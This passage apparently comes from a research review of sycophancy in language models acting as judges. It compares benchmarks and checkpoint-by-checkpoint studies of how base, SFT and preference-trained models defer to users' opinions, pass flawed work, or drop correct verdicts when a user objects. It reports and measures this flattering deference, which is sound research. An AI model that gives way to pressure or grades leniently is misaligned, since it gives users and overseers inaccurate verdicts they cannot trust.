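Current models can show deference with almost no leniency. Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026), in *TrussTutor-Bench*, had 13 models check worked solutions to engineering problems about trusses. When a student simply asked whether the work was correct, the models passed only 30 of 2,795 flawed solutions, about 1%. When a student insisted that correct work was wrong, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the work in 1.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 50.0%, counting only problems that the model had solved itself.

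Some of those rejections may not be deference. Apostolakis and colleagues never asked the neutral question about correct work, so some models may simply be strict. The student also claimed that a professor and the textbook's answer key disagreed with the solution, which is a fair reason for some doubt. The planted errors were easy to see, so the 1% figure might not hold for subtler errors.

Researchers sometimes call either pattern sycophancy. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* tested how well eight models judged whether statements were truthful. Several, including o4-mini and GPT-4.1, did well on true statements and poorly on deceptive ones, which the paper calls a sycophantic tendency. Because the models had no stated view to follow, these errors could come from leniency or from an inability to detect deception.

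A user's stake in the verdict can matter even when the user states no view of the work. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts, each describing the writer's part in a personal conflict. Each model first evaluated the post as a stranger's story and then replied to it as a message from the user. Between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the critical judgments were absent from the replies. Claude never switched from uncritical to critical, and Llama rarely did. This resembles leniency towards the user, but the models were asked for an evaluation only in the stranger's version. Replies that offered sympathy without a verdict counted as not critical, so part of the shift may be due to the difference in task.

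*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) provides some evidence that deference and over-praise have separate causes inside a model. In each of two small open models, the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users' false factual claims. The models then agreed with such claims less often, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces overly positive feedback on users' work. Reducing a model's deference may therefore leave its leniency unchanged.

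### Grading solutions and solving impossible problems

*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* (ICLR 2026) studies sycophancy in mathematics with two benchmarks. One is about grading solutions, including visual material, and sycophancy there means shifting a judgment towards the user's stated belief or preferred answer. In the other, models get self-contradictory problems built with iGSM, a generator of synthetic school mathematics. A model that goes along with the request gives an answer even though the problem has no solution.

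The study's headline rates come from the contradictory problems. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort behaved sycophantically on 36.03% of them, and on 70.24% of those it was competent enough to handle. These figures measure how often the model accepts a false premise, not how often it passes a wrong solution. A model can accept a false premise without judging anyone's work, and it might do so because it assumes that questions are well formed.

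The study also found that RLHF amplified sycophancy and that SimPO, another form of preference training, increased the number of sycophantic failures. That result also comes from the contradictory problems. It is relevant to the training explanation, but because it concerns problem solving, it cannot establish that the same training makes a model a more lenient grader.

### When changing a verdict is reasonable

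A judge that never changes its verdict would look perfect in a test where the user is always wrong. *Pander Score* (2026) acknowledges that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on its measure. Having the user state the right view as often as the wrong one fixes this problem. Let T be the share of wrong verdicts that change to right when the user states the right view, and A the share of right verdicts that change to wrong when the user states the wrong view.

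On Kim and Khashabi's balanced pairs, T − A was 24.6 points in the grading task, 21.1 in the chat with full reasoning and 17.1 in the chat with the flat assertion. Reports also need to give T and A separately, because the difference is zero both for a judge that always switches and for one that never does. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven assistants with correct and incorrect suggestions and likewise found that an assistant willing to change its answer does not necessarily do so selectively.

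Newer models differ greatly in how often they change their position. Shapira and colleagues gave models a conflicting claim that was right in half of the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a source described as trustworthy made the claim, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also ignored most well-supported corrections.

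Shapira and colleagues argue that whether an update is warranted depends on the evidence available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 20% chance of being right, and a user who is right 70% of the time vouches for it. If the user's errors are independent of the judge's, the log-odds add up:

ln(0.2/0.8) + ln(0.7/0.3) = −1.39 + 0.85 = −0.54.

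That is a 37% probability that the answer is correct, so the judge should be less confident in its verdict but still reject the answer. If it moves to 60% instead, it has treated the user as someone who is right 86% of the time, and the increase beyond 37% is deference.

A user's reliability is usually unknown, but researchers can state it in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues did this and found that models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian framework to separate sycophantic shifts from rational ones on tasks without an answer key.

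### Telling a judge which answer is better

In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini compared 100 pairs of answers and then received a message arguing for one answer in each pair. The message expressed doubt, cited experts who disagreed or gave reasons. When it always favoured the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of the verdicts reversed, rising to 74% when the message cited experts. Repeating the original prompt changed only 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none.

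A further control complicates the interpretation of this result as strong deference. Dutta and Moharir also chose the favoured answer independently of the judge's verdict, so the message supported the verdict about half the time. In this control, 19.4% of the verdicts changed, and the judges ended up with the favoured answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request. These figures imply that about 9% of verdicts moved towards the favoured answer and 11% moved away from it, whereas a judge that deferred to the message would have moved only towards it.

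The two results are hard to reconcile. If opposing messages had again reversed 49% of verdicts, about 24% of all verdicts would have moved towards the favoured answer. One possible explanation, which a one-sided test would have missed, is that a judge treated any mention of disagreeing experts as an objection to its verdict, even when the message favoured the answer it had picked.

These messages came after the verdict, but in a typical grading prompt any opinion comes before it. Shapira and colleagues tested the effect of opinions given before the answer, using factual questions. A user's false belief shifted the answers of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models by about the same amount whether the user or only a private grader would see them. Hiding the answer from the user is therefore not enough to prevent deference if the user's opinion stays in the prompt.

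Neither experiment gives a judge the user's preference between the answers before it compares them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) offers a suitable design from another field. Simulated users discussed 38 contested topics with 13 assistants, taking a neutral, supportive or opposing position. A position counts as the assistant's own if it stays the same with all three kinds of user, and as sycophancy if it changes to match the user's. The median rate of sycophancy was 50% when users asked for an opinion and 79% when they argued their side.

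The grading task would replace the three users with three prompts, one stating no preference, one stating a preference for the right answer and one stating a preference for the wrong answer. Each prompt would be run with the answers in both orders. Leniency would be measured separately by having the judge accept or reject the same answers with no preference stated. Both measurements are necessary at every checkpoint, because the tendency to give way to objections arises mostly after pretraining and could change while leniency stays the same.

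## Sycophancy measured at each stage of training

Helpfulness training can make a judge lenient only to the extent that it made the model agreeable, and some of the model's agreeableness may come from pretraining. If a base model already follows any opinion in its prompt, assistants trained from it may do so too, whatever their later training rewarded. A few developers release a checkpoint after each stage, so researchers can give one model the same test before and after SFT and preference training. Yang et al. and Yao et al. both did this in late 2026, and their conclusions about post-training (all training after pretraining) seem incompatible at first.

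### Gap, push and flip

Yao and colleagues gave 13 checkpoints multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The checkpoints have 7 or 8 billion parameters and come from five lineages. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 have separate SFT and DPO checkpoints. For Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the study covers only the base model and the released assistant. (Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base.)

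Most studies count how often the answer changes. Yao and colleagues instead read the probability p of each option at the point where the model would write its answer, and defined

gap = ln p(the model's own answer) − ln p(the suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it.

The gap without the suggestion measures how firmly the model holds its answer, and the push measures how much the suggestion reduces that gap. Both are in logits, the units of log-odds, so a push of one logit multiplies the odds in favour of the suggested answer by about 2.7. The model flips when the suggested answer becomes its first choice, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

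In this invented example, a suggestion shifts both a base model and the assistant trained from it by 3.5 logits on each of five questions. The assistant's logit gaps are twice as large as the base model's.

| Question | Base model's gap, before → after | Assistant's gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → −2.5 (flips) | 2 → −1.5 (flips) |
| 2 | 2 → −1.5 (flips) | 4 → 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 → −0.5 (flips) | 6 → 2.5 |
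| 4 | 4 → 0.5 | 8 → 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 → 1.5 | 10 → 6.5 |

The base model flips on 60% of the questions and the assistant on 20%, although the suggestion shifted both models' logits equally. If the shift in the assistant rose to 5 logits, it would still flip on only 40%. The flip rate can therefore fall during training even if deference grows.

Real checkpoints behave much like this. Post-training multiplied the median lead over the second-choice answer by between 2 and 20, while accuracy changed by at most 17 percentage points. Size made much less difference to a base model's firmness. The Llama 3.1 70B base model had a median lead of 3.5 logits, compared with 5.0 for the 8B assistant. The sentence "I think the answer is B" moved Llama models of both sizes by 2 to 4 logits. A large lead also makes a model less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user is right, so a low flip rate isn't always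 a good sign.

### A claim in the prompt and an objection in conversation

Yao and colleagues used 40 sentences that named an option, varying who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how forcefully they put it. Every base model shifted towards the named option. Base models also ranked the sources much as the models trained from them did. Across ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is nearly always wrong, the released model and its base agreed on the direction of the difference in 196 of 200 cases.

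The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement, so much of this shift isn't deference to anyone. Beyond the effect of that sentence, the opinion of a professor or the user added only about one logit in the base models, but two to four in the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. By this measure, deference begins in pretraining, but at least half of it in these three families came later. The Llama 3.1 lineage stayed close to its base.

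In the second test, the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no alternative. Yao and colleagues sorted the questions that each model had answered correctly into five groups by how firm the answer was. The Llama and Mistral base models gave up at most 20% of their answers in every group. Qwen2.5's base model gave up more than 20% only in its two least firm groups. OLMo 2's base model has no result because it stopped replying with a letter. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

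SFT was enough to produce sycophancy. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave in most often and DPO reduced the rate, whereas in OLMo 2 the rate rose at every stage.

Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched on 61–100% of the questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Most of them switched from firm answers almost as often as from weak ones, a pattern Yao and colleagues call compliance. Under Bayes' rule, a remark of fixed reliability shifts the log-odds of firm and weak answers by the same amount, so models should switch from firm answers less often. Qwen2.5's assistant was an exception, switching on only about a quarter of its firmest answers. The Llama base model switched on about half of its answers, firm or not, so base models switch much less often after a bare objection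 than after one that names an alternative.

### Three pipelines and three benchmarks

Yang and colleagues followed SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B through training with three published benchmarks:

- SycEval asks questions about mathematics and medicine and then argues for a wrong answer. The score is the share of these rebuttals that turn a right answer into a wrong one.
- The Perez test describes a user with a stated opinion and asks the model which side it takes. The score is the share of responses that agree with the user, so 50% is neutral.
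- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice and measures how often the model comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used DPO for preference training, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. SmolLM3 used APO, a method related to DPO, and its final version is a merge of two checkpoints.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
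|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
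| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, three of them with OLMo 3, by an average of 4.2 points. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. This is good evidence that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in these pipelines.

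The 92% figure exaggerates the point, though, because it compares total scores rather than increases. By the same measure, the base models already scored 78–88% as high as the preference-trained models on the Perez test. Tülu 3's score on that test rose 19.9 points from the base model to the end of DPO, and DPO contributed 7.2 of those points, more than a third. The preference stage also isn't the only late stage that matters, since more than half of OLMo 3's total rise came from the final reinforcement learning stage.

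The ELEPHANT averages in the table also exclude two measures that changed substantially. Both come from a part of the benchmark that uses posts by people whom an online community judged to be at fault in a conflict. DPO raised the share of replies that avoided giving these people direct guidance by 18 percentage points for OLMo 3 and 16 for Tülu 3. But the share of OLMo 3's replies that accepted the poster's account of the situation fell by 17 points.

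Yang and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from SFT, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. However, the top datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 contain mathematics word problems about named characters. Solving these doesn't involve flattering anyone, so the direction probably picks up something besides sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data scored higher on this direction than the rejected ones, so preference training favoured it too.

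SFT and preference training also can't be fully separated. Other models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote much of the SFT data, so people's preferences could have shaped the SFT checkpoint indirectly.

### What the base scores mean

On SycEval, all three base models look more sycophantic than the assistants trained from them, but this may be partly due to the prompt. The assistants received the rebuttal as a new chat message, while the base models were given a transcript ending with "Revised Answer:". A model that continues text tends to write a different answer after that heading, whether or not it is deferring to anyone.

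The total also combines two opposite changes.

| Model | Mathematics, base → SFT | Medicine, base → SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.6% → 37.0% | 66.1% → 86.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 76.8% → 46.9% | 84.1% → 86.7% |
| Tülu 3 | 54.6% → 27.6% | 61.2% → 79.6% |

After SFT, the models gave way less often on mathematics and more often on medicine. Greater firmness could explain the drop on mathematics, since a model that can redo the arithmetic has good reason to keep its answer, but SycEval doesn't measure the gap, so this is a guess. SmolLM3 also has a checkpoint between the base model and SFT, taken after extra training on reasoning data. It scored only 24.5%, so relative to that checkpoint, SFT more than doubled the score instead of lowering it.

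On ELEPHANT, the base models often repeated themselves or drifted off the subject, so Yang and colleagues scored only the coherent responses, which were 15–48% of the total, depending on the model and dataset. Including every response would lower the base averages from 41.2% to 30.0% for SmolLM3, from 52.9% to 36.9% for OLMo 3 and from 47.5% to 37.6% for Tülu 3. The coherent responses may come from easier prompts, so neither set of figures is clearly right. SFT raised the score by at least 27 points with either set of figures. Differences in filtering can't explain such a large increase, though the change from a plain prompt to a chat could explain part of it.

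### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the user says. Every SycEval rebuttal names an alternative answer, and half of them come before the model has answered. The benchmark therefore mixes deferring to a claim with backing down in conversation, and it never uses an objection without an alternative, the kind that base models resist. The only base model in both studies, Llama 3.1 8B, switched at similar rates when the user named an alternative, on about half of its answers in Yao and colleagues' conversations and after 59% of the rebuttals in SycEval.

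The studies also agree on the direction of change during preference training. After DPO, Tülu 3 gave way less often in both studies, while OLMo 2 gave way more often in one and OLMo 3 did so in the other. The size of the effect is less certain. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 3's rate more than doubled after DPO, whereas it rose by only 3.3 points on SycEval. In the test with the larger increase, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes it, the user tells the model that it is wrong and should admit its mistake, without giving another answer. DPO may have affected responses to that kind of demand much more than responses to an argument.

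A larger study complicates the claim that giving way to objections starts after pretraining. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, on whether an action was wrong or acceptable, and then added either a user's objection or a neutral remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B abandoned 46% of these verdicts after only a neutral remark. After subtracting this effect, Huang and Cai still found that most lineages gave way to users before post-training began. In OLMo 3, the extra flips caused by an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points when instruction data entered a late stage of pretraining. In Apertus, another open model, the main rise came during supervised fine-tuning.

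Two features of the design may explain the difference from Yao and colleagues' result. The model had not chosen the verdict it was asked to defend, so it may have abandoned that verdict more readily. There were also only two possible verdicts, so an objection to one implied the other, as if the user had named an alternative. Yao and colleagues' dataset with two-option questions was also an exception to the resistance they found in base models.

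Huang and Cai also found that preference training with DPO changed which questions made OLMo 3 Instruct give way under pressure, an effect that a benchmark average could miss entirely. They used earlier checkpoints to predict which questions would make the released model give way most, controlling for how the models answered without pressure. The SFT checkpoint accounted for 53% of the remaining variation and the DPO checkpoint for 92%.

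Two studies disagree about whether base models or assistants are more sycophantic, and the conflict remains unresolved. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared base models and assistants from five families on prompts with misleading cues. The Llama 3.1 base model followed a cue to a wrong answer 11 times, and its assistant did so about 5,950 times. The contrast was similar in three other families, but Qwen2.5's base model flipped about one and a half times as often as its assistant. Yao and colleagues tested four of the same families and found that the base models flipped more often, because they were less firm.

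Only one of the seven kinds of cue was a suggested answer; the others included misleading examples and a fabricated earlier reply by the model. The comparison also counts flips, so a base model that answered few questions correctly without the cue would have had few chances to flip. Either difference might explain part of the gap, but could hardly account for a ratio of more than 500 to one. The chat format is unlikely to explain the gap, because Yao and colleagues tested their base models with and without it and found the same basic behaviour. Running both sets of prompts on the same base models, and reporting gaps and pushes as well as flips, would probably settle the question.

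### What this implies for judges

None of these studies tested the checkpoints as graders of other models' answers. The closest test is in ELEPHANT, where models gave a one-word verdict on people whom the community had judged to be at fault. Tülu 3 cleared 95.2% of them after SFT and 99.1% after DPO, while SmolLM3 went from 81.7% to 54.2%. The person being judged was also the user, so the high rates may reflect siding with the user rather than lenient grading. Tülu 3 also cleared both sides in nearly all of the conflicts it was shown from each party's point of view, so it may have favoured one of the two labels. Two of the base models gave the same verdict almost every time, with OLMo 3 clearing 99.7% of the people and SmolLM3 0.2%.

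Given these results, most inherited leniency should appear by the end of SFT if it follows the general level of sycophancy, and comparing only the SFT and preference-trained checkpoints could miss it. The pattern may also depend on which kind of sycophancy carries over. In Tülu 3, DPO lowered the SycEval score by 5.8 points but raised agreement with users' opinions by 7.2. DPO should therefore make a judge stricter if its leniency came from giving way to arguments, but more lenient if it came from a general habit of agreeing.

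Greater firmness alone can hide a judge's deference, but it can't make the judge more lenient. Suppose a judge accepts an answer whenever its log-odds of being correct are above zero. If post-training doubled all of these log-odds, none would change sign, so the judge would accept the same answers as before. But it would change fewer verdicts when a user objected. A test of deference in judges should therefore record the log-odds of acceptance at each checkpoint, with and without a stated opinion.

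These studies can't rule out leniency that arises without a change in sycophancy. Training on polite, encouraging replies might teach a model to approve of work even when no user has stated a view, and none of the three benchmarks would detect that. Comparing checkpoints also can't show which part of a training stage caused a change, because the data, method and amount of training all change together.

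## Verdicts on truth and authorship at each stage of training

The sycophancy results describe how models treat the person they are talking to. A judge usually grades text by someone else, and training may affect these two behaviors differently. The closest evidence on judging comes from tests that ask checkpoints whether a claim is true or who wrote a text. These tests don't measure leniency directly, but they show when verdicts change during training and how a comparison between checkpoints can go wrong.

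### A poster's job and the truth of a claim

In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested whether a model doubts a claim more when the person who posted it has a lower-status job. The claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, and its ratings served as the ground truth. Each prompt contained four worked examples, a post and an invented poster's profile, and the model had to say whether the claim was true or false. In the most tightly controlled version, four profiles for the same claim differed only in the job, which was either lower-status, such as line cook or warehouse lead, or higher-status, such as accountant or company vice-president.

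A model rarely changes its verdict over such a detail, so the researchers read p, the probability of "false" relative to "true", and calculated

job gap = z(p with a lower-status job) − z(p with a higher-status job),

where z is the function used for d′ and c. A positive gap means more doubt of lower-status posters. When p is near 0.5, a gap of 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points.

On 400 claims, with the predictions fixed in advance, the gap for OLMo 2 32B was −0.009 in the base model, +0.010 after SFT and +0.014 in the final model. The base model was slightly lenient towards lower-status posters and the trained one slightly suspicious of them, by about half a percentage point at most, and most of the change came with SFT. The verdicts themselves lost their leniency but did not become suspicious. About 2% of matched pairs received different verdicts at every stage. These favoured lower-status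 posters by a net 0.9 points in the base model and were nearly balanced in the final model.

A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could identify the job almost perfectly at every stage, so the model did not become better at detecting it. The effect of that information on the answer changed instead. Inherited leniency could work the same way, with the model still detecting a fault but giving it less weight.

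#### Dependence on the training recipe

AlDahoul and Zaki also compared base and final models from six families on 1,792 claims. Llama 3.1 70B and Tülu 3 70B start from the same base model, but Meta's training changed the job gap by −0.002, while the Tülu 3 recipe changed it by +0.021 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.036). The gap changed by +0.023 (0.002 to 0.044) for OLMo 2 32B, which shares training data with Tülu 3. Alibaba's and Mistral's training had no clear effect, and Google's Gemma 3 27B failed a validity check. An effect found in one open pipeline may therefore be absent from others, and the same could be true of leniency.

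The OLMo 2 result also depends on the layout of the profile. It came from a one-line biography, and the change was only +0.001 when the profile listed the occupation on a card. For Tülu 3 70B, the card gave a larger change of +0.032. None of seven commercial models doubted lower-status posters more.

The job gap compares two verdicts on the same claim, so a general readiness to answer "true" cancels out. The commercial models' verdicts on claims without a profile are a better measure of leniency. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini called 68–70% of the true claims false. Their published accuracy implies that they accepted only about 4–8% of the false claims as true, which gives a c of about +1. So a model can have extensive assistant training and still be a very strict fact-checker, at least of political claims that it has to judge from memory.

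### Three pitfalls in comparing checkpoints

Earlier stages of the project produced three apparent findings that AlDahoul and Zaki later rejected, each because of a different mistake.

#### Rescaling the change

Training roughly doubled the models' ability to tell true claims from false ones. Any existing bias may not grow in proportion, and assuming that it does can greatly change the estimated effect of training. In one 7-billion-parameter model, sensitivity rose by a factor of about 2.5. The job gap changed by +0.011, but the change was +0.069 when only the excess over proportional growth was counted.

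These figures imply a gap of about −0.039 before training and −0.028 after. Multiplying the earlier gap by 2.5 gives −0.097. Compared with that figure, the final model seems to have moved a long way towards suspicion, although both checkpoints favoured lower-status posters by similar amounts. AlDahoul and Zaki recommend reporting the raw change first. Greater firmness can still widen the raw gap, but it can't explain the reversed sign in OLMo 2 32B.

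#### Ignoring drift

Training also changes how a model reacts to details unrelated to truth. After training, the effect of a favourite-colour emoji on the verdicts rose or fell by up to 0.029, which is as large as the job effect.

To allow for this drift, the researchers included four irrelevant details in the profiles: favourite colour, star sign, favourite season and pet. They divided the values of each into two groups in every possible way, which gave twelve comparisons, and measured the change Δ in each. The estimate of drift is

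σ²_drift = max(0, average of Δ² − average of SE²),

where SE is the standard error, so the formula removes the part of the variation that sampling noise would produce. A change in the job gap counts only if

Δ − 1.96 √(SE² + σ²_drift) > 0.

For OLMo 2 32B, σ_drift was 0.006. Including it lowers the lower end of the 95% interval from about 0.006 to 0.002, so the effect only just passes. Two other sets of claims gave changes of +0.043 and +0.033, so the effect is less likely to be due to chance.

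A study of leniency needs a similar baseline, such as how much the criterion moves between the same checkpoints on yes-or-no questions that don't involve approving anyone's work. If the model now answers "yes" more often in general, its higher acceptance rate is not specific to grading.

#### Failing to notice that a model can't do the task

A checkpoint can produce plausible numbers without judging anything. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore required each checkpoint to put at least half of its probability on "true" and "false" combined, to separate true from false claims by at least 0.5 on the z scale, and to doubt a poster more after two earlier false posts.

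Five of the 11 models failed. Tülu 3 8B, which both stage-by-stage studies of sycophancy used, could not separate true from false claims well enough. After training, Olmo 3.1 32B put at most 3% of its probability on the two answer words, so any job gap calculated from that 3% would be weak evidence of how it judges.

### Judging authorship and negated statements

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their trained versions. The models classified German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries as written by a person or an AI. They also classified English statements as true or false, including negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

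Laubrock calculated d′ from how each model ranked the texts by the relative probability of its two possible answers, so the value doesn't depend on a threshold. A negative d′ means that the model ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, which a shift in criterion can't cause.

| Task | Model | Base | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, textbook summaries | OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
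| Authorship, textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Authorship, newspaper articles | OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Truth, negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Truth, negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Truth, negated statements | OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Truth, varied facts | OLMo 2 7B | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.84 |

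The highest value that the test of negated statements can register is 4.54.

Training lowered sensitivity to authorship in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Including two other prompt wordings, the average drop was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with every wording, so the average is more trustworthy than any single row of the table. Probes separated human from AI texts with a median d′ between 1.35 and 3.70, depending on the type of text, so the information needed for a correct answer was available throughout.

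As with sycophancy, most of the change had happened by the end of SFT. One exception was the conversational version of OLMo 3 on chat messages, where d′ was still −0.09 after SFT and fell to −0.30 after DPO.

#### A base model that rejects almost everything

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus called nearly every negated statement false. Probes could still read the correct answer from the models' activations without error. A probe trained on plain statements ranked the negated ones in reverse, which suggests that the dominant signal was whether the city and country matched, regardless of the word "not". SFT largely corrected the models' answers.

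This case shows how a false-accept rate can mislead. A base model that rejects nearly everything accepts almost no false statements. With a d′ of 3.36 and a neutral criterion, the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 would accept about 5% of the false statements and 95% of the true ones, so its false-accept rate would have risen only because the model had begun to do the task.

#### Fake hotel reviews

Laubrock's models also judged 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them fakes written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Every final model called between 83% and 92% of the reviews truthful, so each must have accepted at least 66% of the fakes, and some at least 80%. This resembles leniency, but the models could barely tell real reviews from fake ones (d′ was between 0.00 and 0.86). The published shares cover only the final models, and without results from earlier checkpoints we can't tell whether training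 produced the bias.

### How the prompt shifts the criterion

In the authorship task, c describes a model's bias toward answering "human" or "AI", not toward approval. Laubrock used it to test whether changing the prompt moves the threshold without affecting sensitivity.

| Change to the prompt | Average change in c | Average change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts raised from 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
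| Order of the two answer options reversed | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Sentence added that half of the texts are by AI | 0.42 | 0.13 |

All three mainly moved the criterion, c. In a third of the comparisons between the 20% and 80% prompts, c did not move because the model gave almost every text the same answer under both prompts.

Trained models also reacted much more strongly to the stated share. By Bayes' rule, raising it from 20% to 80% should add ln 16 = 2.77 to the log-odds of "AI". The base models added between 0.18 and 1.40, while five of the six trained models added between 3.67 and 10.93. Part of the difference is because training made all the models' log-odds more extreme. Relative to that wider spread, the reaction still grew in five families, but when the sentence stating the share was reworded, it grew in only one of the three families tested.

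When judges are compared, a hint in the grading prompt could affect some checkpoints more than others. If the prompt includes a statement that most submissions are correct, a trained model may accept far more answers than its base model simply because the hint influences it more.

### Adding 2,000 labelled judgments

Laubrock fine-tuned the base OLMo 2 7B model in five ways to test whether training data can change a judgment. All five versions were trained on the same 20,000 conversations, and four were also trained on about 2,000 short judgments of German news texts. The table shows d′ for authorship, averaged over three training runs.

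| Added judgments | New texts from the same source | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, formal texts labelled "AI" | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic of the text | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

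Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of news and textbook texts but made its judgments of chat messages worse than guessing. This is probably because features typical of AI-written news are more common in human-written chat messages than in AI-written ones. The model's answers on individual chat messages support this explanation, as they had a correlation of 0.68 with the predictions of a probe trained only on news, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels.

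These judgments made up less than a tenth of the training examples, so a small amount of grading practice can strongly affect how a model grades. In OLMo 2's SFT data, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, and none to judge authorship. A change in leniency during SFT could therefore come entirely from grading examples that happen to be generous, rather than from agreeable replies to users.

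Training on random labels taught the model to answer in the right format but gave it no valid standard, and its criterion ranged from −1.10 to +2.33 across the three runs. A change in criterion after one training run may therefore be partly due to chance, so an experiment on leniency needs several runs of each version.

The study shows that labels can steer a judgment, but it doesn't explain why sensitivity to authorship fell in the first place. OLMo 2's official SFT lowered d′ to about −0.5 on newspaper and textbook texts, and training on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce this drop. Laubrock used only about 2% of the official data and a lighter form of fine-tuning, and either difference could be the reason.

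### Whether a base model can judge at all

A more basic objection to any comparison between a base model and an assistant is that, if the base model can't grade, part of the difference between them comes from the assistant having learned to grade at all. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, ran into this problem when they asked base and assistant versions of two models to score texts against written criteria. The texts were scientific papers, public comments on proposed regulations, and short stories, with 24 criteria for each kind.

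To check that each judge worked, the researchers mixed 30 real texts with 30 made of scrambled words. They required the judge to score the real text higher in at least 80% of the possible pairs of one real and one scrambled text. The base version of Gemma 3 12B did so in 75% of pairs for papers, 47% for comments and 63% for stories, while the assistant version did so in 99.9%, 81% and 100%.

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B did better on this check (78–99%), but it only gave scores of 0 and 10. The assistant version gave the same score in 67–95% of cases. Passing the check is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a judge to be useful.

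Spangher and colleagues rewrote the instructions for each judge, but this did little to improve how well its scores predicted people's decisions. On scientific papers, Gemma's base version rose from 0.559 to 0.568 and its assistant version from 0.663 to 0.668, where 0.5 is chance. The gap between base and assistant versions is not universal, since Llama's two versions were about equal on stories, at 0.601 for the base and 0.592 for the assistant.

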